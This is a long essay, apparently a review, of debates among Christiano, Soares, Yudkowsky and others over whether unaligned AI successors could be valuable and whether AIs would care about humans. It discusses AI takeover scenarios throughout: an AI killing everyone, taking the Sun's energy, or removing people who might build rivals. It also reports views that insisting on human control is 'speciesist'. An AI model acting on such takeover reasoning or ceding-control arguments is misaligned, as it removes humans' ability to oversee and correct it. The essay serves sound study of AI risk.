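The usual argument that a random AI is unlikely to maximize human values appeals to their complexity. Arbital's *Complexity of value* cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake and says that nobody could encode it in a page of computer code. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* concludes that a random AI is very unlikely to maximize human values, because they have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest program that specifies them is long. If the specification takes 1,000 bits, a random string of that length has one chance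 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of matching it, or about one in 10³⁰¹.

That calculation is about one exact target, but the cosmopolitan would accept many, including the goals of every wonderful alien civilization that she would come to value if she understood it. If 2⁹⁹⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings described such goals, a random choice would succeed about once in a thousand tries. Those odds are still poor, but far better than one in 10³⁰¹. Nobody knows the real count. As one critic pointed out in 2009, the claim isn't well defined until someone says how to sample the possible goals. The complexity of human values therefore can't by itself show that cosmopolitan value is fragile. Showing that requires a judgment about what most other goals would produce, and the best support for that judgment is still that most goals don't refer to minds or their lives at all.

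The argument also assumes that one agent gets its way. Another commenter in 2009 agreed that relentless pursuit of an imprecisely chosen goal would probably make a dull universe, but thought this could happen only if a single agent gained an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Venkat Arun, a computer scientist, expects natural selection to take over among machines built to produce paperclips if no central authority enforces that goal. He thinks partnerships, communities and even wonder could follow. But competition might instead strip those things away, as Bostrom feared in 2002.

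Since training shapes an AI's goals, the "poor aim" part of the lottery comparison fits worst. The argument also needs the premise that training will leave out or distort something essential to a good future. The Arbital entry *Complexity of value* gives a reason to expect trouble. An AI trained to get true answers on many problems may learn a general method that works on new ones, much as humans came to understand general relativity although hunter-gatherers never dealt with anything like it. But if goodness has no such simple core, an AI trained to act well in situations A, B and C may act badly in a very different situation D.

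But acting badly in D covers a great deal. An AI that lost its sense of humor would have gone wrong, and its future might still be splendid. To get to "almost nothing of worth", the error has to hit something essential, or the AI has to pursue its slightly wrong goal so hard that everything else gives way. (Katja Grace, an AI researcher, later objected that machine learning already copies complicated things such as human faces without losing anything essential, and mathematicians have since studied when small errors become large ones. Other writers have asked whether the same reasoning would condemn humans whose values differ from one's own.)

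*Why no interesting unaligned singularity* states the missing premise more boldly. It argues that powerful training on an arbitrary task won't produce interesting goals unless developers seriously change the method, just as evolution had no way to produce an agent that wants to maximize its genetic fitness. One commenter replied that human values might be more generic than they appear.

Evolution is an awkward example for the pessimist, though, because it missed its target and still produced creatures who value friendship and music, as the title of *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe to ever generate human values* points out. But one good result doesn't show how often such failed searches end well. A commenter there also stresses that AI systems won't by default face anything like the pressures that shaped humans. If developers did recreate those pressures,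 the commenter would expect AIs that care about one another and not about us. Such AIs might not waste the future, but humans would have to be very lucky even to be kept as pets.

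## Aliens and AIs as possible successors, 2018–2022

If evolution produced creatures worth caring about on Earth, it may have done so on other planets, and in principle people could simulate it on a computer. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano considers handing the world to a civilization that evolved inside a simulation. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), Nate Soares asks what a random alien species would do with our part of the universe. Both give rough estimates of how much value they expect from such successors.

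### Why Christiano rejects automatic sympathy

Christiano asks which AIs people should be glad to put in charge even though those AIs aren't trying to do what anyone on Earth wants. He counts an AI as a good successor if he would rather give it the world than accept a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, that gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be worth more than 0.9.

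Christiano finds that many people think we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. They agree that a paperclip maximizer would be a problem, but don't expect a real AI to want anything so dull. He thinks they are comparing AIs to children, as Moravec did, and that corporations are just as good a comparison. You can picture our automated children spreading through space and making their own strange art, or an "automated PepsiCo" doing so to maximize profit or some garbled remnant of it. He considers neither comparison remotely accurate, but the second shows that the optimists have assumed something they need to argue for.

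Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Christiano separates caring about an AI's welfare from approving of what it wants. He fears that passionate arguments for caring about AI welfare will lead people to approve of what AIs want. He thinks an AI's preferences matter most for the long-run future, because a powerful AI's preferences will shape everything after it. In the comments he adds that if an AI wants some object for its own reasons, and the object happens to be conscious and have good experiences, the total value will probably still be negligible because nobody is optimizing for it. That is close to Yudkowsky's premise that good things come about because somebody values them.

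Christiano also worries that companies will soon be able to build AIs optimized to win sympathy. He imagines a world that has built something like PepsiCo but seemingly more human than humans, where anyone who doubts it looks like a moral monster. He grants that people can also make the opposite mistake, and that they have been terrible to creatures who deserved better. To address both dangers, he proposes studying what we are building and treating it compassionately while we remain unsure.

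### The case for some unaligned successors

Christiano disagrees just as firmly with people in AI alignment who think no unaligned AI could be a good successor. He starts from the golden rule. He wants to help people who can offer him nothing in return, largely because he would want them to help him if their places were reversed, and he feels much the same about aliens. It would bother him if Earth cheated the people of Alpha Centauri, for many of the same reasons it bothers him when one country cheats another.

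Our position toward an unaligned AI could be similar. Humans have all the power in that relationship, but only because we got here first. If alignment is hard, people who insist on keeping that power may run a serious risk of extinction, or of building an AI that nobody would be happy with. A "good cosmic citizen" might prefer to hand over to something utterly alien. Christiano would find this extremely compelling if the AI came from the same distribution of possible civilizations as humanity did. Real AIs presumably don't, so he invents a way of building one that nearly would:

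1. Simulate an Earth and let evolution run, restarting as often as necessary, until it produces an intelligent species with a civilization.
2. When that civilization is slightly less mature than ours, show its members the real world.
3. Give them control of it.

The newcomers would have some advantages over us. They would run on computers and think perhaps a thousand times faster than we do, so an ecological disaster wouldn't threaten them much. They also wouldn't be far slower than any AI they built, which should make their alignment problem easier.

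If every civilization did this, each would give up its own world and receive another's. But some would accept a new world and keep their old one too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 civilizations and that half are "nice", meaning willing to hand over control rather than risk extinction. The other 50, the "mean" ones, risk extinction from AI, and 45 survive. If the nice ones took the same risk, 45 of them would survive too. If they instead hand their 50 worlds to civilizations chosen at random, about 25 worlds go to nice civilizations and 25 to mean ones, which leaves nice civilizations with about 25 worlds instead of 45. But if they can test the simulated civilizations and hand over only to nice ones, nice civilizations end up with all 50 worlds.

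Christiano gives two reasons for joining such a scheme. First, under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before finding out which position it occupies. Someone who doesn't yet know whether her civilization will be running the simulation or living inside it would want both civilizations to be nice. Second, we have little basis for assuming that we are on the outside deciding about some aliens, since we may be inside a simulation ourselves, being examined. If so, we get out by showing that we would hand over control. So even a person who cares only about what her own choice causes might prefer joining to a 10 percent risk of extinction, unless she thinks she can fool the examiners.

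The tests are harder than they sound. One commenter pointed out that the simulated civilization has to be generous only to civilizations that would apply the same test, because one that gives its world to anybody is no better than a random choice. The definition of "nice" therefore refers to itself. The simulators also might be unable to watch the civilization make its decision, since running a civilization that is itself running simulations might take more computing power than they have. The commenter thought that predicting the aliens' decision without watching it might be about as hard as alignment. Christiano was more hopeful. He thought that anyone able to rerun evolution could see how the aliens behave under a huge range of conditions, and could even recruit some of them to explain the rest.

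If only a tenth of simulated civilizations would accept the deal, Christiano says, the simulators need about ten tries. He counts this as a tenfold increase in the resources required, but a cosmopolitan also has to ask what happens to the people in the nine simulations that fail, who may have suffered everything that evolution and history inflict. He thinks the simulators could avoid running a whole modern world by testing individuals and small groups, which would take fewer resources. This would reduce the problem of what happens to those people but not remove it.

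Christiano calls the plan "completely insane" and a hideously intractable way to make an AI. The plan matters because it gives an example of an unaligned AI that he would plausibly welcome, which raises the question of how much could change before he would no longer welcome it. He doubts that a civilization's moral value depends on whether its simulated planet was 10 percent smaller than ours, or on whether the simulators nudged some chance events toward life. He doesn't claim to know where the boundary lies, but he expects that if there are any good successors, there are many.

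But part of the reason for welcoming these successors has nothing to do with how they would live. A reader suggested separating successors that would use our galaxies well by our standards from those that are good "indirectly", because handing over to them leads to aligned AI getting control somewhere else. Christiano said he was weakly inclined to care more about the indirect kind, though he found the distinction muddled. A civilization could pass his test by being strictly fair to others who pass it, and still have no music or jokes. He would be right to keep such a bargain, but keeping it wouldn't show that he admired how the civilization used the galaxies it was given.

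### Is a good successor simply an aligned one?

One commenter thought Christiano had confused having roughly human values with getting those values from deliberate design. The commenter argued that if we would trust a simulated civilization with the universe, surely that is because we expect it to share our values to some extent. An unaligned AI would then be morally valuable exactly "when it is, in fact, aligned".

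Christiano uses the word more narrowly, calling an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants. If she prefers oranges and the AI buys her apples because it wrongly believes she prefers them, he still calls it aligned, since it was trying to please her. The simulated aliens aren't trying to please anyone on Earth, so he calls them unaligned however much we might admire what they do. When another reader pointed out this definition, the commenter agreed that it cleared up the apparent confusion, but still thought that moral worth depends on what an AI does and that its intentions toward us matter only for predicting that.

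The commenter is right that we can't call a future good without using some standard of ours, but it doesn't follow that the successor has to hold that standard. As the commenter also says, we can value a mother's love for her children without loving them ourselves.

Christiano would still much rather build an aligned AI. It would leave people free to think for longer and then choose a stranger successor if they wanted one, whereas giving the universe to an unaligned one would be irreversible. He treats a good unaligned successor as a "plausible Plan B". In 2018, his best guess was that deciding which AIs would qualify was the highest-impact question in moral philosophy. People can leave most moral questions until they have an aligned AI to help, but they may need to answer this one before then. He thought hardly anyone had worked on it, even compared with alignment, and that it might be much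 easier. One reader suggested starting with consciousness, to better understand how much experience different futures would contain and how pleasant it would be. Christiano answered that the AI's preferences seemed far more important.

Pressed for a number, he guessed that a future in which unaligned AI flourishes on its own terms would recover 25 percent of the expected value lost by failing to align it. He added that more thought could bring this down to zero or push it above 90 percent. (His 2023 argument that AIs might have some small kindness toward humans is a separate one.)

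### Soares's seven outcomes

Soares wants a "wondrously alien" future, but he expects AI built with anything like current methods to turn the reachable universe into a wasteland. To show how he can believe both, he sorts futures into seven categories and estimates how likely each is under different kinds of control, though he warns that the numbers are unstable guesses. He wrote the post with his colleague Rob Bensinger, who suggested many of the categories.

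The table below covers humans who somehow never build superintelligence. "Left alone" means that no aliens interfere either. In the next column, aliens may turn up, and Soares gives a 50 percent chance that an evolved species overpowers humanity, 30 percent that a misaligned AI built by aliens does, and 20 percent that humans stay in control. The last column shows what these figures imply about a random alien species, assuming that a misaligned AI always produces the "unconscious meh" outcome. Soares gave odds in whole numbers, so the implied figures could be off by several points.

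| Outcome | Meaning | Humans left alone | Humans who may meet aliens | Random aliens (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 14% | 3% | 1% |
| Weak utopia | Short of that, but at least as good as filling space with glorious, merely human civilizations | 68% | 15% | 3% |
| Pretty good | Short of that, but at least as good as filling space with lives like a fairly happy person's in 2022 | 3% | 21% | 41% |
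| Conscious meh | Short of that, but no worse than empty space, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% | 15% | 28% |
| Unconscious meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% | 42% | 22% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than empty space | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

On these figures, a random alien species has roughly a 45 percent chance of doing at least pretty well and about a 6 percent chance of making things worse than if nobody had come. This fits Soares's statement that he would be glad of many alien civilizations. But he gives them almost no chance of a utopia, whereas he gives ordinary humans left alone more than 80 percent. He suspects the aliens' future would lose "orders of magnitude" of cosmopolitan value compared with the unassisted humans' future. He ranks humans helped by a friendly superintelligence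 highest, followed by unassisted humans, random aliens and misaligned AI, and he expects a large drop at each step.

Soares also thinks a species without consciousness might have more than negligible value, whereas in *Value is Fragile* a mind without consciousness loses nearly everything. He puts the odds that lots of advanced alien species are sentient at only 1 to 2 or 1 to 3, assuming he isn't hugely mistaken about consciousness. He guesses that the most common kind of alien is an unconscious "brother" that does something cool with its galaxies. He thinks people might decide on reflection that such a species, with a rich history and a weird culture, is better than an empty universe even if none of its members feel anything. He considers the question open and doesn't want anyone to settle it soon.

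### Why he ranks aliens above AIs

Soares expects AI training to miss its target, as evolution did with humans. He says that this kind of target gets replaced by many separate desires. Evolution's target was leaving descendants, and the desires that come from it seem to him much more likely to overlap with human values than the desires that come from whatever training makes an AI smart as quickly as possible.

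Soares thinks human sympathy spread beyond the family partly because our ancestors weren't clever enough to calculate exactly what each favor would gain them, and that human intelligence then advanced too fast for natural selection to narrow their sympathies again. Evolution also has to build a brain from a much smaller genome, a constraint that doesn't apply to gradient descent. Soares expects many aliens to share some of this history but thinks AI training is unlikely to recreate it.

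He makes a similar argument about consciousness. He suspects it depends on an odd shortcut in how brains model themselves. He thinks other evolved species might or might not have developed this shortcut, and that training for intelligence would probably not produce it. He is about 90 percent confident that if people made hundreds of unrelated superintelligences at random, fewer than 1 percent would be conscious. He withholds most of the model behind this figure, so a reader who expects consciousness to come with intelligence has little reason to accept the figure.

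Soares doubts that making AI training more like evolution would help. Developers could put many AIs together and reward them for multiplying, but he thinks they would get the details wrong and that the machines would differ from animals in too many other ways. Christiano's scheme partly avoids this objection because it simulates the planet and its creatures as well as the competition, but for the same reason nobody can carry it out. Soares's ranking would face a stronger challenge if AIs picked up from human writing some of what evolution gave people, as *Varieties of Doom* expects. He also admits that he is generalizing from one species.

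His fondness for aliens doesn't depend on their returning it. He imagines ant-people who trade with humans only because they can't get away with killing them and laying eggs in their corpses. He would be charmed by them anyway and keep his treaties with them. But he would not give them a bigger share of the universe, even if humanity's region held three times as many resources as theirs. He thinks handing over a third of it to make the two equal would lose more in cosmopolitan value than it gained in fairness.

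A critic will ask what is cosmopolitan about preferring the values of one's own species. Soares answers, much as Yudkowsky did in 2009, that cosmopolitanism is itself a human value, not an average of what all possible minds want. If the ant-people were about to annihilate a weaker species, a cosmopolitan shouldn't give up part of her compassion for the victims as a compromise with the ants. This is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency, but it also narrows the range of successors he would welcome, because he thinks cosmopolitan value is just as fragile as ordinary human values. One reader who began filling in her own probabilities stopped because she couldn't tell whose idea of value to use, and was told to use her own.

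### A dead Earth or an expanding AI

In 2018 a commenter on Christiano's post argued that if good aliens could one day reach our part of the universe, an expanding AI of no moral value would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed everybody. The war, they reasoned, would leave the stars for the aliens.

A simple calculation shows when this holds. Let a future steered by humans be worth 1. If Earth dies, aliens later fill a share *p* of the space that we would have filled, and their use of it is worth *v* per unit. A misaligned AI fills all of it at value *u*. The dead Earth is better when

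*p* × *v* > *u*

For illustration, if *p* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.4, a dead Earth is worth 0.2. An AI with *u* = 0.01, something close to a paperclip maximizer, is far worse, but one with *u* = 0.3 is better. Both outcomes are very bad compared with 1, and the calculation leaves out the human deaths, which may be just as numerous either way.

Soares's views fit the first case. He thinks aliens would do much better than a misaligned AI, so in his scheme *u* is a small fraction of *v*. But if we read Christiano's 25 percent as a value for *u*, it gives the AI 0.25 against the dead Earth's 0.2. Two people who would both welcome good aliens can therefore disagree about which of these disasters is worse. The alignment researcher Eric Neyman raised the matter directly when Neyman, in *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, asked whether a world under misaligned AI "rounds to zero". One person replied that it is probably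 somewhat worse than having no spacefaring civilization from Earth, because of the potential for aliens, but considerably better than leaving distant galaxies unused forever. That person credited perhaps half of its value to the AI itself and half to acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who can't communicate but can predict each other. (Matthew Barnett, who cites Christiano's post in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that such futures aren't clearly bad by the standard of total welfare.)

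The share *p* matters as much as the two values. In the second case above, with *v* = 0.4 and *u* = 0.3, a dead Earth becomes the better outcome once aliens would take more than three quarters of the space. Work from 2025 on whether other civilizations would replace ours follows this logic and concludes that people who want to improve the long-run future impartially should give more weight to stopping a misaligned AI from spreading into space. A reader of that work observed that the argument assumes alien civilizations would do more or less fine.

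Soares gives reasons to expect both a high and a low *p*. He argues that intelligent life probably arises fairly easily, since humans appeared early in the history of the universe. He also argues that many species would expand at a sizable fraction of the speed of light. Yet he expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away. In a note he supposes that they are 500 million light-years away, and says that if humanity died, all the stellar fuel within that distance would go to waste. This claim seems too strong if the aliens keep expanding, since many stars burn for billions of years and would still be shining when the aliens arrived.

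The arrivals might also not be the kind of aliens he hopes for. Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. For unassisted humans, he puts the chance of being overpowered by evolved aliens at 50% and by alien-built AIs at another 30%, so three in eight of the conquerors would be misaligned AIs. If the same proportion holds among whatever fills the space left by a dead Earth, and those AIs are also worth 0.01, the value of the dead Earth in the first example falls from 0.2 to about 0.13. That is still much higher than the value of the AI from Earth.

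In all these examples, the worst an AI can do is waste the universe. Another commenter on Christiano's post, who cares most about reducing suffering, pointed out that a superintelligence might build vast numbers of worker minds and make them feel pain if pain were the most efficient way to direct them. An AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to look for a kinder design. In that case *u* would be negative, and a dead Earth would be better than such an AI even if no aliens ever came.

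## Whether AIs would care about other minds by default, 2023–2025

Soares ranks misaligned AI far below aliens partly because he doesn't expect it to care about anyone. He made this argument in a short 2023 post, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano replied in the comments, and the two argued at length about whether an AI might care just enough to leave people alive.

### The Ant Queen and the puppet shows

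Two parables take up much of the post. In one, the ant-people from Soares's 2022 post, who trade with humans only because they can't kill them, return with a queen. The humans suspect a misunderstanding and ask whether the queen is sentient. When they learn that she is, they say that surely all sentient life comes to see that the wishes of other sentient beings matter. The drones disagree and tell them "that's a you thing".

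The queen is no more open to moral argument than a paperclip maximizer would be.

The other parable is about two engineers training a language model. The first doubts that an AI would be obsessed with a single thing. The second replies that humans would look obsessed to a "squiggle maximizer" (a relative of the paperclip maximizer), because they would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy civilizations and leave none for squiggles. The first engineer is hoping that the AI's values will at least be complex when the model becomes superintelligent. It burns all humans for fuel, along with the young alien civilizations it reaches, and builds galaxies of puppet shows. The shows are complex in the technical sense, since no two puppets ever say the same thing. But nobody is watching them, and the AI, which never had feelings, took itself apart long ago.

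This is a good answer to anyone who thinks complicated goals guarantee a worthwhile future, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce such goals. Christiano thought that if the story is persuasive, it's because the AI's values still sound so silly and because the AI kills everyone along the way.

Soares then distinguishes selfish human desires, like his own taste for vanilla ice cream, from broad ones, like the wish that everyone should have ice cream they enjoy and that aliens should get whatever satisfies aliens. He wants AIs to share the broad desires and doesn't mind if they prefer chocolate. But he writes that although the cosmopolitan dream is about others, "it's written in our hearts; it's not written in the stars". He thinks a desire doesn't become compelling to every mind just because it includes everyone.

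He says he is only stating his position, so that readers will stop thinking he is a "carbon chauvinist". He believes his critics think he is demanding that AIs share human tastes, such as liking vanilla. In his view, they also assume that AIs will automatically develop a broad concern for other minds, though that concern is also peculiar to minds like ours.

The title's claim that AIs wouldn't automatically care about other minds is hard to dispute, but it doesn't imply that getting them to care would be difficult. One commenter suggested that people became cosmopolitan because they evolved in groups where helping others benefited the helper, and that training AIs together in settings that reward cooperation might be enough. Another reader suspected that Soares was preparing to move from the modest claim to the stronger one, but he said he wasn't.

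### Christiano's case for small kindness

Christiano accepted the modest claim and thought it important because it helps explain why handing the universe to AI would be such a serious decision. But he objected to the impression that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) reprinted much of the exchange because the dispute still seemed unresolved.

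He defined kindness, for this purpose, as the share of its resources that an agent would spend helping existing weak beings get what they want. Soares thought "kindness" had too many other associations and preferred "pseudokindness". They ended up debating "pico-pseudokindness", or small kindness, since "pico" means a trillionth.

Christiano's main evidence is that people care about weaker beings. They care a little about what cows want, apart from any pleasure they take in having cows around. They kill cows, but for things that matter to them. He is confident that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the wishes of whatever weak beings existed. An AI that would spend less than a trillionth would be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species we have observed, so he finds it striking that anyone could be 90 percent sure that AI will be that unkind.

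A reader who would spend much of their own money to end factory farming replied that they wouldn't be bothered by a future with no chickens. The reply is a fair warning about the example, but Christiano's definition concerns the chickens that exist now and doesn't require anyone to want more of them.

He also expects AIs to have messy preferences, which gives kindness many chances to turn up. Suppose a mind has *n* independent preferences of equal weight, and each has probability *q* of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is

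1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a mind has a million preferences, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is about 63 percent. A single kind preference would then determine how a millionth of the mind's resources are used. If one training process instead makes either all the preferences kind or none of them, the chance falls to one in a million.

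Soares and Yudkowsky attribute human kindness to accidents of our history, such as feelings for kin that extended to strangers. Christiano answers that AI training has accidents of its own, since developers reward AIs for pleasing people and train them to imitate people, who are somewhat kind. He also counted about ten separate causes in Yudkowsky's explanation. If each adds a little kindness, he argues, other minds probably have their own sets of causes, and the sum of many small causes tends to vary less than one big cause. The opposing argument he found most compelling is that evolution shaped humans while they were still dumb, whereas developers keep training AIs as they get smarter. But he thinks this would remove kindness only if being kind made the AI do worse in training.

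None of this made him relaxed about AI. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent and called such a takeover something to avoid strongly. Responding to *But why would the AI kill us?*, another of Soares's 2023 posts, he named three likelier causes of death than indifference:

- AIs at war with one another might strip the Earth to get ahead.
- A fairly weak AI might be unable to secure its position without killing people.
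- An AI might have wishes about the Earth, or about humans, that are incompatible with our survival.

Small kindness would do little to prevent the first two, and the third could easily outweigh it.

### What it would cost to spare people

Soares argues that an AI that didn't care at all would take the Sun's energy, leaving the Earth to freeze. It would also burn the biosphere, since it could use both energy sources. And it would have a reason to get rid of people, who might otherwise build a rival superintelligence.

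Christiano answers that an AI would gain very little by killing humanity. He guesses that doing so would increase its resources by roughly one part in a billion to one part in a trillion, so even a tiny preference for keeping people alive would outweigh the gain.

By common estimates, the Milky Way has 100 billion to 400 billion stars. A billionth of them would be 100 to 400 stars, and a trillionth would be a tenth to four tenths of one star. Even a tenth of a star would be ample. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so a tenth of the output of a star like the Sun would be some 220 million times the sunlight we live on. An AI that spread beyond the galaxy would have far more to share.

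An AI that kept the Earth livable would probably lose more from delay than from forgone sunlight. Building industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by about a month. A month hardly matters to a patient AI with billions of years ahead of it. But if an AI values any gain 10 percent less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay would take away about 0.9 percent of the value it expected, almost nine million times as much as a billionth. One commenter therefore suggested training AIs to be patient.

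Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) argues against people who think a superintelligence would spare us just because doing so would take so little of its resources. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, and says Arnault would refuse. The comparison works against people who expect a gift from someone with no wish to give. Christiano's argument, however, starts from at least a faint wish to give, and he notes that people would gladly spend more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, about $100 a year, on treating fictional characters well.

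### Help that remakes the people it helps

Soares conceded that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences "in precisely the right way", the people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubted both that the AI would find the right way and that humans themselves have small kindness.

He said he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could instead help the fish grow into beings who understood friendship. Likewise, he would expect people who met a young alien civilization to teach the aliens friendship rather than grant their wishes or leave them alone. So even when satisfying others' preferences takes few resources, a helper may spend those resources on a similar project it likes slightly better. An AI with its own notion of improvement might use a trillionth of its resources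 to turn people into something they would hate to become. He asked whether an AI that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up.

Christiano thought most people would behave better than that. If some creatures hated the help people proposed, people would try something else. They wouldn't need to work out what the creatures would value on reflection to see that they shouldn't murder them. Another commenter pointed out that a helper who is afraid of doing harm can leave the creatures alone.

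Christiano has the stronger argument about whether AIs would kill people, because hardly any human preference is easier to detect than the wish to stay alive. Soares's worry fits slower changes, where people agree to each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. During the exchange, Soares said he had become somewhat more inclined to think that a random misaligned AI would keep people around and warp them rather than kill them.

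### Kindness that fades, and wishes that are cruel

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought a little kindness might exist in an AI of roughly human ability and still disappear as the AI went on thinking. He compared this to people's concern for the gods, which faded because people stopped finding "gods" a useful way to describe the world, not because they became harsher. An AI might likewise stop finding "existing beings" or "preferences" useful concepts. Or it might stay kind, but toward an idealized human that it liked better than any actual one.

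One reply was that an AI with any kindness would steer its reflection away from results it would find horrifying. Habryka answered that the results could horrify us without horrifying the AI. Christiano didn't believe that people would give up 99 percent of their kindness toward existing beings if they had enough time to think.

Nobody can check either prediction, but Habryka's view is awkward for the cosmopolitan claim. He thinks it more likely than not that, on reflection, he would give no special consideration to those who happened to be alive in 2022. If he is right, a future in which nobody alive now was spared could still pass Yudkowsky's test of what people would value after full reflection.

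A commenter on *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* argued that slight caring would be especially likely to erode if many AIs competed for resources. The commenter allowed for two exceptions. Patient AIs might put off acting on their values until they had made secure agreements, or a single AI might get so far ahead that it had no rivals. The second is the situation that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most, but a faint wish to spare people could survive in it.

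A disturbing objection accepts Christiano's reasoning and extends it. A commenter asked why an AI that could pick up a trillionth part of kindness from its messy origins couldn't also pick up a trillionth part of pleasure in the suffering of enemies, or in power over others. From a purely selfish point of view, the commenter thought they might prefer an AI that simply killed everyone. Christiano saw little in training that would favor spite, because an AI gains nothing from it there. The commenter suggested that spite could come from training AIs against one another, or from a developer's attempt to teach a sense of justice. Keeping humans alive may take only a tiny share of an AI's resources, but that doesn't by itself make survival look good, because a hundred stars could also support an enormous amount of cruelty.

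### Three questions in one dispute

People in this debate repeatedly treat three questions as one: whether an AI values any other minds, whether it respects the minds that already exist, and whether the future it creates is worth much. A few hypothetical AIs show how the answers can differ.

| Imagined AI | Values other minds? | Respects those that exist? | Makes a valuable future? |
|---|---|---|---|
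| A paperclip maximizer | No | No | No |
| Lets people live freely on a billionth of its resources and fills the rest with puppet shows | A little | Yes | Barely |
| Kills everyone, then fills the galaxies with happy, curious new minds | Yes | No | Yes, leaving aside the killing |
| Spares people only because it struck a bargain, and spends the rest on a rich conscious life of its own | No | In its conduct | Perhaps |
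| Keeps people alive to torment them | Only as victims | No | Worse than nothing |

On the second row, Christiano could be right that people survive and Soares could still be right that almost everything is lost. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats a version of this as a serious possibility, suggesting that training on human writing might give AIs about as much regard for humanity as people would have for an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses. The AIs could then keep us alive using few resources and retain control of the rest of the future.

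The third row is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks that good values would make an AI safe. An AI that wanted only to create as much happiness as possible might take everyone's atoms to do it. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later used such cases to separate niceness from having good values.)

### What the 2025 book says

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to these questions in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5* gives two central reasons for rejecting more hopeful stories: humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and AIs are unlikely to care about us even slightly.

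*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* responds to the argument that AIs would be at least slightly kind to us. It argues that an AI that behaves well 95 percent of the time isn't 95 percent nice, because it may behave well for reasons that stop applying once it has more options. It also casts doubt on whether AIs will pick up preferences from whatever ideas appear in their training text, suggesting that this tendency is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure.

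They then suppose that an AI does want "free people getting what they want" and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it. They still think the hope is probably an illusion, because the AI's other preferences would distort this one. People who want to preserve nature might still give anesthetic to animals that larvae are eating alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve people would probably want to change them too.

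Even without such edits, the AI could interpret its wish in many ways. It might grant every request, including one to end humanity. It might hold people to the morals of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and say that very few kinds of slight caring lead to a wonderful future.

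A long list of bad interpretations doesn't show how likely an AI is to choose one of them. Christiano's earlier reply also still applies. An AI that cared what people wanted could ask them, and most people would object in advance to being ruled by someone's foolish wish or passed over for nematodes. An AI could know what people want without caring about it, but here the authors have granted some caring for the sake of argument. Several of their examples also leave people alive, so they support the book's title less well than they support the view that slight caring wouldn't produce a good future.

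Yudkowsky and Soares don't think survival on such terms would be enough anyway. In a note, they say it would be a "cosmic-scale tragedy" if humanity ruined all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe and ended up in a terrarium.

*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* quotes the AI researcher Richard Sutton asking whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all. It replies that killing everyone who stands in the way of your vision is "supervillain behavior", however good the vision. It also predicts that the AIs would be a poor replacement for us, and reprints the puppet-show parable to illustrate this. It supports building superintelligence someday, once humanity understands far more about how to do it, but argues that until then, backing off is best both for people alive today and for the long-term future.

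That overlooks some people alive today. A commenter on the 2023 post noted that a long pause may mean many of them die of old age. A pause could still be the right choice despite that loss.

The reply may also miss what Sutton believes. In the 2023 exchange, Soares thought Sutton assumed that AIs would naturally be cosmopolitan. But Christiano had asked Sutton, who agreed that, other things being equal, handing the future to uploaded human minds would be better than handing it to powerful AIs. As Christiano understood him, Sutton objected to the alternative to handing over the future to AIs, because he expected it to be a society that kept AIs as slaves. Someone with that view can agree that cosmopolitan values don't arise automatically and still think it would be wrong for people to insist on control.

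## The charge that fear of AI is prejudice, 2015–2025

Some people who would accept AI successors think that insisting on human control is a kind of bigotry. In the best-known example, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" at a party, meaning that Musk was biased toward his own species.

### What Page and Musk reportedly said

Musk did much to spread the story. In April 2023 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that Page had used the word in front of witnesses, and he cheerfully accepted the label, according to LifeSiteNews' *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to create a 'digital god'* (2023). That September his biographer gave a fuller version in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), which describes the two men arguing at Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley. Musk warned that AI might make humans irrelevant or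 extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence, or even in consciousness, since that would be the next stage of evolution. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light. Page asked why consciousness in a machine would be worth any less, and when he accused Musk of bias, Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

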